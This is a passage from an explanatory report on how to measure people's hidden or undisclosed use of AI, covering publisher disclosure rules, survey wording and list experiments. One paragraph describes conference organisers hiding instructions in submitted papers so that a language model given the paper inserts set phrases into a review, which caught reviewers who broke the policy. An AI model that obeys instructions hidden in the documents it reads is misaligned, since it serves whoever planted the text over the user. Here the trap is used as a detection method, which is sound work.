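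| ICML 2026, Policy B | Reviewers | Language models may help reviewers understand a paper and polish a review, but not judge the paper or write the review |

Under these rules, authors who use AI to correct spelling should tell Springer Nature, but as of April 2026 they did not have to tell Elsevier. Springer Nature's earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* exempted AI-assisted copy editing from declaration, but in August 2026 *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) placed "extensive copy editing or writing support" in an amber category that calls for caution. An author who has had a chatbot smooth every paragraph must judge whether that counts as extensive.

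Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure rules, but none of the main societies specified which details a declaration must contain. In *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) expect consultation on a draft shared standard, the "Vancouver Standard", to run into early 2027.

Researchers disagree about what needs declaring. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02, translating a paper 3.31 and writing or editing code 2.96, while editing a paper for readability fell below 2.5. Ratings dropped by 0.44 points when a person closely supervised the AI, so an author who checked every sentence may feel little duty to mention the AI. Declaring AI translation can also reveal that the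 author isn't a native English speaker and expose the paper to prejudice.

Authors mostly declare the uses that their colleagues care least about. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI declarations in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Of these, 96.5% mentioned editing text and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Editing is probably much more common than generating data, so the difference doesn't prove that authors hide more serious uses. But one declaration appeared word for word in 95 submissions, which suggests that some authors were trying to satisfy a requirement rather than describe what they had done.

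### Why researchers stay silent

Avi Staiman, who trains researchers in responsible AI use, gives six reasons why they don't disclose it in *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026). The main one is fear that one of the several editors and reviewers who handle a paper will dislike AI and recommend rejection. Authors also find the rules unclear and the paperwork burdensome, and some know that publishers rarely check. Others confuse AI use with plagiarism and try to make it undetectable. Staiman's academic editing company has seen a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

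Some authors persuade themselves that they have nothing to declare. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes authors who don't count an early discussion with a chatbot because they see it as scaffolding that they later replaced. They may also compare themselves with someone who accepts AI output unchecked, rather than with someone who works unaided. A vague declaration lets them comply with disclosure rules without revealing how much the AI contributed.

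Many researchers admit in surveys that they have not disclosed their AI use. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, report on a survey of more than 1,000 researchers, of whom 69% used AI frequently or occasionally. A third of respondents had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, though some of them may have had none to disclose. In medicine, only 9% had never disclosed it and 70% said they always did. Junior researchers may disclose their AI use less often. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which about half of all AI use went undisclosed, rising to more than three quarters among PhD students and early-career researchers.

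Low response rates make survey figures on AI use hard to generalise. For *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research*, Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues (2025) emailed 8,000 US social scientists and received 284 complete responses (3.56%). Half of the invitations asked about AI and half about machine learning. Among those who answered about AI, 27% said they had never used it. The true share could be higher if researchers with no interest in AI ignored the email, or lower if researchers who hide their AI use ignored it.

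*Academics and Generative AI* (Yamamoto Ravenor, 2025) surveyed 214 university teachers, all of whom had used AI for work. It combined answers to mild questions, such as how much AI had contributed to a finished piece of work, rather than asking bluntly whether AI was necessary. It also asked whether teachers would share their work prompts for research. The published results treat willingness to share and a written comment of at least 20 characters as signs of reflection, and report them together. Of the 119 teachers who said that AI had changed their practice and differed in kind from earlier software, 44 showed at least one of these signs, so at least 75 did not give a plain "yes" to sharing their prompts.

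That reluctance is weak evidence of concealment. Teachers could answer that they needed more information, and those who didn't refuse were invited to leave contact details. Some may also have been reluctant because their prompts contained unpublished ideas or students' work. The survey can't provide an adoption rate either, because everyone in it used AI.

### Confusion and habit

Many people who don't disclose their AI use may not intend to deceive anyone. Staiman points out that software companies have built AI into search, email and word processors, so authors can use it without noticing. A survey of 777 researchers, cited by Mohapatra and Pruthi, suggests that some don't disclose AI use because they consider it appropriate or because it has become normal. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) argues that authors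 shouldn't have to report help with writing, because the original case for requiring disclosure has weakened as the tools have changed and more scientists use them.

Unclear rules cannot explain every case. ICML reviewers stated which of the two policies they preferred, and the organisers assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either. The organisers then hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a language model insert particular phrases into a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 506 reviewers who had used AI despite agreeing not to. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them. They made no judgement about anyone's intentions, and some reviewers may have forgotten which policy applied to them. The method mainly catches people who paste a paper into a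 language model and copy its answer, so more careful rule-breakers probably escaped.

A missing declaration of AI use in a paper is a poor predictor of how its author would answer a survey. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that only about 0.1% of 75,000 papers declared the use of AI writing tools, yet many researchers readily say in surveys that they use AI.

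## Wording a direct question about AI use

In the three US surveys that Allen compares for the end of 2025, 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. The surveys took place within weeks of one another, so growth in AI use explains very little of the difference. They also differed in what they measured, how they worded their questions and who answered them. Researchers need to account for these differences before treating a gap between two surveys as a sign of hidden use.

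### How much weighting explains

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's business survey, in which a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 5,000. The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, which weights firms by employment. Large firms adopt AI more often, so this weighting raises the figure. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census Bureau's answers by employment, 18% becomes 32%.

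| What the figure counts (late 2025 to early 2026) | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in a business function | Someone at the firm | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Someone at the firm | 32% |
| Firms where workers use AI for their tasks | Someone at the firm | 23% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Someone at the firm | 41% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers | 41% |
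| Firms that generate text with language models, weighted by employment | Executives | 54% |
| Firms that use any AI technology on a list, weighted by employment | Executives | 78% |

Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The other 46 points are the gap between two estimates of the share of employment at firms that use AI. The weighted Census figure suggests that wording and the choice of respondent matter more than sampling and the unit counted, at least between the two surveys of firms. Allen thought sampling and the unit counted were probably the biggest source of variation, but Allen's note does not include the weighted figure.

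Starting from the executives' figure gives a similar answer. Without weights, their 78% falls only to 69%. But 27% of the firms in that sample had 250 or more employees, compared with 0.9% of all US firms, so even the 69% heavily overrepresents large firms.

The executives also had more ways to say "yes". *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) counted a firm as an adopter if the executive ticked any item on a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles, visual content creation and "other". Counting only text generation lowers the figure to 54%, still far above the Census Bureau's 32%, even though the Census question covers AI of every kind.

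Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are well placed to know what their firms do. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) doubt that this explains the gap, because a similar one appears in Germany. There, 65% of firms use AI according to executives, but only 26% do according to the official European survey. That survey is meant for the person in charge of IT and offers a similar list of technologies. Growth probably explains part of the German gap, since the European figure dates from early 2025 and the executives answered in January 2026. In the UK, the executives' figure rose from 61% to 71% over roughly the same months. Growth of that size in Germany would still leave almost 30 points unexplained.

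Bick and colleagues suggest that question order may have contributed. The executives first reported how many hours a week they personally used AI, with Microsoft Copilot as one of the examples, and then whether their firm used it. Someone who has just reported using Copilot for an hour a week is unlikely to say that their firm uses no AI. Repeating the survey without the personal question would show how much that question affects the answers about the firm.

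### The Census Bureau's change of wording

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". In November 2025, it replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) treats the change as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not set up but can analyse much as if they had. The adoption rate had climbed gradually to about 10% under the old wording and was 17% under the new one.

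Firms can't have taken up AI that fast, so most of the extra seven points must come from firms that were already using it for marketing, administration or finance and had correctly answered "no" to a question about production. The pattern across industries fits this explanation. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services, a much smaller proportional increase. A furniture maker that writes its advertisements with a chatbot isn't using AI to produce furniture, whereas a law firm that drafts contracts with one is using it to produce its service.

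In the same month that it changed the wording, the Census Bureau also began asking a long set of additional AI questions, which could have made respondents think harder about where their firm used AI. But it stopped asking them in February 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at between 17% and 20% from December to May. The new wording is therefore the likelier cause of the step from 10% to 17%. Because the change also broke the series, that step is not evidence of growth.

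### Hidden use or a narrow question?

Before the wording changed, surveys of US workers put AI use at around 35% to 40%, while the Census Bureau's figure for firms was 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed's economists think the gap was mostly due to measurement, though another possible explanation was that millions of people were using AI without their employers knowing. They consider the jump after the wording changed the clearest evidence of a measurement problem, and they also cite a comparison with Europe.

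In the official European survey, firms select the AI technologies they use from a list of eight, and those that use any then report what they use them for. In early 2025, 20% of firms in the European Union used AI. Of these, 35% used it for marketing or sales and 21% for production (4% of all firms), so a question about production alone would have missed most of them.

Bick and colleagues used the relationship between the two rates across European countries to predict what a broader question would have found in the United States. About 7% of US firms used AI for production in early 2025, which implies that 34% used it for any purpose. That would be close to the rate among workers and would largely resolve the puzzle. But when the Census Bureau asked a broader question later that year, only 17% of firms reported using AI.

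Firm size explains some of the shortfall. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, and excluding them from the US data too changes the comparison to 30.0% predicted and 19.4% found. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the European list, which may remind respondents of uses that a single general question would not. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau tried a list of 18 technologies and found that 8.8% of firms used AI, compared with 5.0% on its standard question. But the list covered the last six months and the standard question covered the last two weeks, so the longer period may explain some of the increase.

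The prediction itself may also have been too high. In Europe, the rate for any purpose is about five times the rate for production, but in the United States the broader question raised the rate by a factor of only 1.7. European firms could tick marketing and accounting separately, so they had no reason to count those uses as production. American firms had one question, and some that used AI only for marketing may have answered "yes" because "no" seemed to deny using AI at all. If so, the 7% already included some of the uses that multiplying by five was meant to add.

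The European comparison explains well why the old figure for firms was so low. It is weaker evidence that workers hide little, because the share of firms using AI can differ from the share of workers using it even when nobody hides their use, as in the imaginary economy described earlier, where the shares were 10% and 40%.

In the Census Bureau's later figures, respondents said that workers used AI in 23% of firms, which account for 41% of employment. In the survey of workers, 41% said they used generative AI for their job. Both figures can be right only if every employee at those firms uses AI. If 60% of them did, firms with at least one AI user would have to account for about 68% of employment (0.41 ÷ 0.60). Either many firms' respondents missed AI use among their own staff, or the survey of workers overstates it. Other differences may contribute, since the survey of workers includes government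 employees and only about 10% of businesses answered the Census Bureau, but they would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

Workers aren't necessarily hiding the AI use that a respondent misses, since the subject may never have come up. The comparison shows that firms probably undercount their workers' use, but it can't distinguish use that workers hide from use they just haven't mentioned.

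Allen doubts that unauthorised use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI. But if firms that generate text with language models account for 54% of employment, about three quarters of their workers would have to use generative AI for the total to reach 41% of all workers. That share is possible, though high enough to suggest that some executives don't know about all of their staff's AI use.

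Executives may also overstate AI use if they feel the pressure to report it that Allen describes. Allen notes that they also expect larger productivity gains from AI than their employees do. But in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 91% of US executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and 28% of respondents across the four countries said that they did not use AI at work. People determined to look enthusiastic would probably not have given either answer. Still, ticking one box on a list of technologies is a much weaker claim than reporting a productivity gain, so pressure could still have inflated the 78%.

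### Writing the question

A good question first defines the tools and names some of them. In their surveys of workers, Bick and colleagues define generative AI in one sentence, give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, then ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They name products because some people know the products but not the general term. A list can also miss some users. Until 2025, the European list had no category for generating pictures, video or sound, so a firm that used AI only for these could count as a non-user. An "other" option reduces that risk.

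The definition should also specify whether AI built into other products counts. Bick and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because respondents may not think of tools like the AI summaries above Google's search results. A researcher studying concealment has good reason to leave these out, since people can't hide use they are unaware of. A researcher studying how far the technology has spread may want to ask about them separately.

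People can easily remember the past two weeks, but a question about that period can miss those who use AI only occasionally, such as an accountant who uses a chatbot only at the end of each quarter. A question about the past year includes the accountant but relies more on memory. Asking about both periods adds one question and avoids having to choose.

Frequency needs its own question because "using AI" can mean using it daily or only a few times a year. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. A journalist could accurately report from this survey that more than half of employees use AI or that about one in six do, depending on which frequency counts as use.

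When a question doesn't say how often someone must use AI to count as a user, respondents decide for themselves. Of the workers who told Bick and colleagues in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job, about 86% had used it in the previous week. Gallup's users include many more occasional ones, which suggests that people who open a chatbot twice a year tend to answer "no" when simply asked whether they use it. This may help explain why Gallup found slightly more users at about that time, 46% according to *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026). Another possible reason is that Gallup asks about AI in general, not just generative AI.

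Surveys can report similar shares of people using AI but different shares using it daily. In *What the Data Really Say About Americans’ AI Use* (Yan, 2025), 58% of employed Americans never used AI at work, so 42% did, and 15% used it daily. Gallup found almost the same overall use in the second quarter of 2025, at 40%, but *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reports daily use of only 8%. Comparisons of daily use across surveys are therefore likely to show large differences that have nothing to do with behaviour.

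Frequency scales also let people hide part of their use. An employee who is uneasy about relying on a chatbot every day can tick "a few times a month" without feeling that this is quite a lie. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 employees use AI daily and a quarter of them understate it like this. Measured daily use falls from 16% to 12%, but the measured share who use AI at all is still correct. That share may therefore be the figure least distorted by embarrassment, though it is the least informative about how much work AI does.

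Question order can change the result even when respondents aren't concealing anything. Until August 2025, the US survey of workers first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and only those who had were asked whether they used it. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, tested the effect of this order by randomly asking some respondents about use first. When the survey asked about awareness first, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% when it asked about use first. Among people who had heard of it, the share who used it was about the same in both groups. If that share was 55%, for example, the adoption rate would be 43.8% with the original order and 48.6% with the new one.

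The three economists suspect that some people denied having heard of generative AI to avoid further questions, so they raised their 2024 estimates by five to six percentage points. A researcher studying hidden use who compared the uncorrected figures with, say, software records could easily have mistaken impatience with the survey for embarrassment about using AI.

Surveys of firms also need a "don't know" option, since without one an unsure respondent has to guess or skip the question. Gallup added the option in 2025 to its question about whether an employee's organisation had introduced AI, and warns that earlier results are no longer comparable. The reported adoption rate also depends on how the publisher treats these answers. If 18% of firms answer "yes" and 10% don't know, adoption is 20% among firms that gave a definite answer, but could be as high as 28% of all firms if all those that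 don't know use AI.

Researchers can catch many of these problems before the survey through cognitive testing, in which they ask a small number of people to answer draft questions and explain what they took each one to mean. The U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) records two rounds of such tests, completed in June 2025, before the additional AI questions went out. These interviews can reveal that a shopkeeper doesn't regard advertising as "producing goods or services", but measuring how much the misunderstanding changes the national figure requires a random split like the one in the survey of workers.

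The table gives one possible set of questions for an employee survey. A survey of firms would need a different set.

| Purpose | Possible wording | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Define the tools | "Generative AI tools write text or code, or make images, when you ask them to. Examples are ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude." | People know a product but not the general term |
| Set the scope | "Include AI features in other software if you chose to use them." | People disagree about built-in AI |
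| Measure regular use | "In the last four weeks, on about how many days did you use one for your job? If none, enter 0." | Each person sets a different threshold |
| Find occasional users | "Have you used one for your job at any time in the last 12 months?" | A short period misses rare use |
| Find out who supplied it | "Did your employer provide the tool you use most?" | Researchers mistake informal use for hidden use |

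### Making honest answers easier

Clear wording doesn't help if people understand the question but prefer not to answer it truthfully. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly with subjects such as drug use, and have generally found that people admit more when they fill in a questionnaire alone than when an interviewer asks them. Most large surveys of AI use are already online, so this finding applies mainly to employers and universities that rely on interviews, focus groups or a show of hands.

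Answers may also depend on who sends the questionnaire. Employees who receive it from their human resources department may reasonably assume that their manager will see their answers, even if they are promised confidentiality. An outside sponsor reduces that worry, but respondents may still care how they look. The executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey are unpaid, and Yotzov and colleagues think that some take part to maintain their relationship with the Federal Reserve. Those executives have little to fear from answering honestly but may want to appear up to date.

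A promise of anonymity has to be believable. An employee who follows a personal link and then enters a team, an age group and a job title will realise that they can be identified. It is safer to ask only for details the analysis needs, publish results only for groups above a minimum size, and explain both rules in a sentence or two before the first question about AI. Such assurances tend to help modestly on sensitive subjects, but long, solemn ones can put people off, perhaps by making the questions seem more dangerous.

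Anonymity also makes it harder to check who is answering. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specific groups were impostors. The Atlanta Fed avoids this by verifying every executive's identity, but the executives then know that its staff could connect them with their answers. A survey team can get some of the benefits of both verification and anonymity by checking identities at recruitment and then storing the answers separately from the names.

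Some surveys ask people to promise honesty. Bick and colleagues drop anyone who will not commit to giving their best answers or who finishes in under two minutes. These checks help screen out people who click through without reading. They probably do little against concealment, because someone who has decided to hide their AI use can make the promise and take their time.

Researchers can also word the question so that using AI seems normal, for example by starting with "Many people now use AI tools for parts of their job" or by asking "how often" instead of "whether". Experiments with such wording on other sensitive subjects have had mixed results. With AI, the wording also risks encouraging non-users to say they use it, which some already have reason to do.

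Suppose that friendlier wording raises the reporting rate among users from 80% to 88%, but also raises the false-claim rate among non-users from 2% to 6%. Where half of employees use AI, the reported share rises from 41% to 47%, which is closer to the true 50%, although false claims offset half of the remaining non-reporting. Where 10% use AI, the reported share rises from a nearly accurate 9.8% to 14.2%, which is far too high. A neutral opening such as "Some people use these tools for their job and others do not" seems safer where AI use is rare or management is promoting it.

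None of these measures removes the shame people feel even when nobody else will know. Anonymity protects a translator from clients who might pay less, but not from the feeling that a real translator wouldn't have needed the help. She may decide that last week's chatbot draft didn't count because it was only a starting point, and answer "no" on a form that nobody could trace to her. Specific questions can make this harder, because "Did you paste a text into a chatbot to get a first draft?" is more difficult to deny than "Do you use AI?", but a person who wants to avoid admitting it still can.

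It is also hard to tell whether a privacy measure has worked. Researchers who study drug use often assume that the version of a questionnaire with more admissions is the more honest one, because few people falsely claim to take drugs. That assumption is unsafe for AI use because some people exaggerate it. Adding an invented product to the list of tools provides a partial check. If 3% of respondents say they use it, at least some of the "yes" answers about real tools are careless or false too. A version of the questionnaire that raises reported use of both the real tools and the invented one may not have made anyone more honest.

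## List experiments and randomised response

Two survey methods protect people who doubt that a survey is anonymous. With both, an answer doesn't show what the person did, even if the researcher knows who gave it. In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. In randomised response, something random, such as a spinner, hides what each answer means. Researchers can still estimate what share of the whole group did the thing being studied.

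### How a list experiment works

An employer could start with four ordinary statements about the last four weeks:

- I joined a video call for work.
- I travelled abroad for work.
- I ate lunch at my desk.
- I started work before 8 a.m.

The researcher randomly splits the staff into two groups. The control group sees four statements, and the treatment group sees the same four plus "I used a generative AI tool for my job." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. An employee in the treatment group who answers "three" hasn't admitted to using AI, because any three of the five statements could be true.

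Since the split is random, the four ordinary statements should be true about equally often in both groups. Any other difference between the averages must come from the fifth statement. If 500 people in the control group count 950 true statements between them, and 500 in the treatment group count 1,200, the averages are 1.9 and 2.4. About half of the staff therefore use AI:

estimated share = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

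A list experiment works only if the lists are assigned at random and people count truthfully. Giving one list to the day shift and the other to the night shift would violate the first condition. The method reduces the fear of exposure but not self-deception, so the translator who decided that her chatbot draft didn't count as AI use would leave it out here too.

Finally, the extra statement must not change how people answer the others. Someone who finds a statement about AI among statements about lunch may suspect a trick and give a lower number. If 5% of the treatment group each leave out one ordinary statement for this reason, the estimate falls by five percentage points. Statisticians call this a design effect, and they can partly test for it. Without this effect, an extra statement can only raise a person's count or leave it unchanged, so the share of people who count, say, one or fewer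 should not be higher in the treatment group, except by chance. This test can miss a small design effect.

### Choosing the statements

The method doesn't protect people whose true answer is the highest possible number. If all four ordinary statements are true of an employee who also uses AI, the honest answer is "five", which reveals the AI use. An employee who answers "four" instead lowers the estimate, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect can occur when the ordinary statements are all rarely true, because an answer of "one" then looks suspicious and an AI user may say "zero" instead.

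List experiments usually include one statement that is true of almost everyone and another that is true of almost nobody, so that few people answer with zero or the maximum, either of which would reveal their answer to the sensitive statement. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, also let students who saw seven statements choose "0 or 7" as a single answer, so that nobody had to reveal which of the two applied. Newton then treated all these answers as zero, because only one person in the control group had said that all six ordinary statements were true. With 640 people in the treatment group, each true seven recorded as a zero lowers the estimate by about one percentage point.

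Statements that tend to exclude each other, such as working mostly at home and working mostly in the office, make people's counts more alike and the estimate more precise, but they protect respondents less. If exactly two ordinary statements were true of everyone, an answer of "three" would reveal that the sensitive statement was also true.

It also helps if the sensitive statement doesn't stand out. When Sehgal and colleagues asked people on Prolific whether they had used AI to help complete a study there, all the ordinary statements were also about Prolific, such as one about starting a study and deciding not to submit it. They chose the statements after two pilots, and each list had one that many people agreed with, one that few did and one in between.

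People can also misunderstand the task. In Newton's pilot, the only true statement on a practice list was the fifth, and many students answered "five" instead of "one". Newton reworded the instructions, added an example and labelled the statements with letters. Sehgal and colleagues made everyone complete a practice count correctly before continuing.

### Cheating with ChatGPT in Vietnam

Nguyen and Goto ran their list experiment at Thai Nguyen University in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, so their results are not a guide to current rates. They randomly divided 1,386 undergraduates into three groups. The control group saw four statements about ordinary matters, such as having received a top mark or planning to take a summer course. The second group also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT in assignments or tests, and the third group instead saw the four statements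 plus one about intending to cheat this way. The control group then answered direct questions about whether they had cheated with ChatGPT and whether they intended to.

The average count was 1.821 in the control group and 2.058 in the group whose list included the statement about past cheating. The difference implies that 23.7% of students had cheated with ChatGPT, but only 9.6% said so when asked directly. If the list estimate is right and nobody falsely confessed, about 40% of those who had cheated admitted it (9.6 ÷ 23.7).

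That figure is very uncertain. The list estimate had a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. The share of cheats who admitted it would be about 92% at the low end of that interval and 26% at the high end. The interval for the 14-point gap between the two methods runs from about 0 to 28 points. When Nguyen and Goto adjusted for differences between students and between schools, the list estimate fell to as little as 20.4%, which would reduce the gap to 11 points, with an interval that includes zero. The experiment is reasonable evidence that some students hid their cheating, but it can't show how many.

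There was no such gap for the intention to cheat. The list estimate was 21.6%, and 22.5% of students said directly that they intended to use ChatGPT to cheat. The university could punish past cheating, with expulsion for repeat offenders, so students may have felt safer admitting to a plan. But the interval for this gap runs from about −15 to 13 percentage points, so many students could still have concealed their intention.

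The results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto estimate that 33% of women in their third year or above had cheated, 43 points more than among women in their first two years. That puts the share of newer women who had cheated at −10%, which is impossible. The newer women counted 1.775 statements on average when the list included the cheating statement and 1.875 when it did not. The standard error is 12.7 points, so chance alone could explain the negative estimate. Some newer students may also have lowered their count to distance themselves from the cheating statement. The test for a design effect found no problem, but it covered all the students together and could have missed one in a single group. Nguyen and Goto recommend stringent management of women in their final years, but a comparison with an impossible estimate is weak support for that.

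### How many people it takes

Most of the noise in a list experiment comes from the ordinary statements. Students differed widely in how many were true of them, for reasons unrelated to cheating. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the counts in the two groups, and each group has *n* people, then

standard error = √((*v*₁ + *v*₂) ÷ *n*)

The counts that Nguyen and Goto published give variances of about 0.96 and 1.19 for the two groups, which sum to 2.15. A standard error of two percentage points would therefore require 2.15 ÷ 0.02², or about 5,400 people per group. If the true share were 23.7%, a direct question would require only about 450 people in total for the same precision.

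Few employers could run a survey that large. With the same variances, a survey of 1,000 employees would have a margin of error of about 13 points. If half of the staff used AI and four in five users admitted it, the direct question would give 40% and the list experiment should give 50%, but the ten-point difference would be within the margin of error.

The double list experiment gets more information from the same people. In Sehgal and colleagues' version, 1,996 people each saw two lists of three ordinary statements, with the AI statement added to one at random. Each person was in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other, and the researchers averaged the two estimates. The standard error was about 2.3 points, whereas it would have been about 4.6 points for a single list with the same number of people and the Vietnamese variances. Part of the improvement comes from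 using everyone twice, and part probably from shorter lists and better statements.

### Results from the UK and from Prolific

Newton's survey also took place on Prolific, in August 2024, among UK undergraduates in their second year or above. The list experiment suggested that 21.9% had used AI to cheat in the previous 12 months, compared with 8.9% who said so directly. These results are close to the Vietnamese ones, but Newton's direct question included an option that the list did not. Students could say that they had used AI but didn't know if it was cheating, and 9.4% did. If all of these students counted the cheating statement as true when answering the list, the comparable direct figure would be 18.3%, and most of the gap would disappear.

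Newton also recruited the two groups in alternating batches of about 100, which is not quite a random split. The published extrapolation to almost 650,000 students across the UK needs particular caution, because its confidence interval runs from about 270,000 to a million and it assumes that first-year and postgraduate students cheat at the same rate as those in the survey.

Sehgal and colleagues found much less concealment. Their double list experiment estimated that 14.2% of people had ever used AI to help with a Prolific study, compared with 11.3% of the 504 other people who were asked directly. The difference could easily be due to chance. Their statement didn't use the word "cheat", so people probably had less reason to hide their AI use.

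| Study and behaviour | Asked directly | List estimate (95% interval) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto: has cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% (10 to 37) | 14 (0 to 28) |
| Nguyen and Goto: intends to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% (8 to 35) | −1 (−15 to 13) |
| Newton: has cheated with AI in the past 12 months | 8.9% | 21.9% (9 to 35) | 13 (0 to 26) |
| Sehgal and colleagues: has ever had AI help on a Prolific study | 11.3% | 14.2% (10 to 19) | 3 (−2 to 8) |

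Both figures could be wrong even though the gap between them is small. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the chat histories of 408 other Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the people in the survey also used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, they alone would make up about 43% of the whole sample, three times the list estimate. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since the 408 workers had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to ask for help. But a list experiment can't detect use that people have forgotten, and someone who asked ChatGPT one question during a study in 2023 may well not remember it.

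Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on ordinary AI use among employees. The Prolific study is a closer substitute than the studies of cheating, but it covers paid work for which researchers usually want a person's own answers. Taken at face value, its figures imply that about 80% of people who had used AI said so when asked directly (11.3 ÷ 14.2). An employer could use that rate as one scenario, but not as a measurement of its own staff.

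A list experiment at work could also give a lower figure than the direct question. Non-users who want to impress a manager gain nothing by adding one to their count, because nobody can tell from it whether they use AI. Where management promotes AI, a list estimate well below the direct figure would therefore suggest that some people exaggerate their AI use when asked directly.

### Cheating at 20 American universities

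Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues studied a far larger sample, more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in the United States. *Science* published their study in May 2026. The students answered its questions in spring 2024, when about two thirds of them used generative AI. Chirikov told Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley that the study used an indirect method so that students could answer more honestly about cheating.

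The main result is that at least 9% had used AI to cheat. Press accounts differ on whether this is a share of all students or only of those who used AI. Kapoor gives it as a share of AI users, which would make it about 6% of all students.

The rates for different groups seem to fit Kapoor's version better. Among daily users, 26% had cheated with AI, compared with 7% of monthly users. Almost 40% of students used AI at least monthly. If 9% of all students had cheated, and people who used AI less than monthly cheated no more often than monthly users, then about 18% of those who used it at least monthly must have cheated. That would require a large share of them to be daily or near-daily users. If the 9% refers to AI users, only about 10% of those who used it at least monthly need to have cheated.

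Chirikov calls the numbers conservative, partly because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed. They are also more than two years old. Kapoor gives no result from a direct question for comparison, so the 9% estimates how many students cheated, not how many hide it. The 9% also leaves out AI use that students consider legitimate, as do the studies in Vietnam and the UK, so it can't be used as an adoption rate.

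### Randomised response and the crosswise model

Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. *Do they really wash their hands?*, a study of hygiene during the COVID-19 pandemic, explains it with an example about exams. A student spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. Depending on where it stops, the student answers either "Have you ever used a cheat sheet during an exam?" or "Have you never used a cheat sheet during an exam?" The interviewer hears the answer but doesn't know which question the student answered. Because the researcher knows how often the spinner selects each question, they can estimate how many students have cheated from the overall share of "yes" answers.

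In another version, each person flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or say "yes" regardless. The results are simple to analyse, but honest people may dislike having to say "yes" to something they haven't done.

The crosswise model needs no spinner or coin. People see two statements at once, one sensitive and one harmless, and say only whether their answers to both are the same or different. The researcher has to know how common the harmless one is. Suppose that 1,200 employees see these statements:

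- I used a generative AI tool for my job in the last four weeks.
- My mother was born in November or December.

About one person in six was born in those two months. If 30% of the employees use AI and everyone follows the instructions, the answers are:

| | Mother born in November or December | Mother born in another month |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI (360 people) | 60 answer "same" | 300 answer "different" |
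| Does not use AI (840 people) | 140 answer "different" | 700 answer "same" |

The researcher sees only that 760 people, or 63.3%, answered "same". Let *m* be that share and *q* the share of mothers born in November or December. The formula in *More than random responding*, rewritten with these letters, then gives the true share *p*:

*p* = (*m* + *q* − 1) ÷ (2*q* − 1) = (0.633 + 0.167 − 1) ÷ (0.333 − 1) = 0.30

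Many crosswise surveys use the respondent's own month of birth. That would be a mistake in a staff survey, because the human resources department knows employees' birth dates and could work out the answer of anyone it identified.

The crosswise model needs far fewer people than a list experiment for the same precision. With the 1,200 people in this example, its standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with about 6 for a list experiment with the Vietnamese variances and 1.3 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. A harmless statement that is true of closer to half of people would protect respondents better but make the estimate less precise. At exactly half, the answers would contain no information about AI use.

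No study seems to have used randomised response or the crosswise model to measure AI use, so the evidence on how well they work comes from studies of other topics.

### False confessions and careless answers

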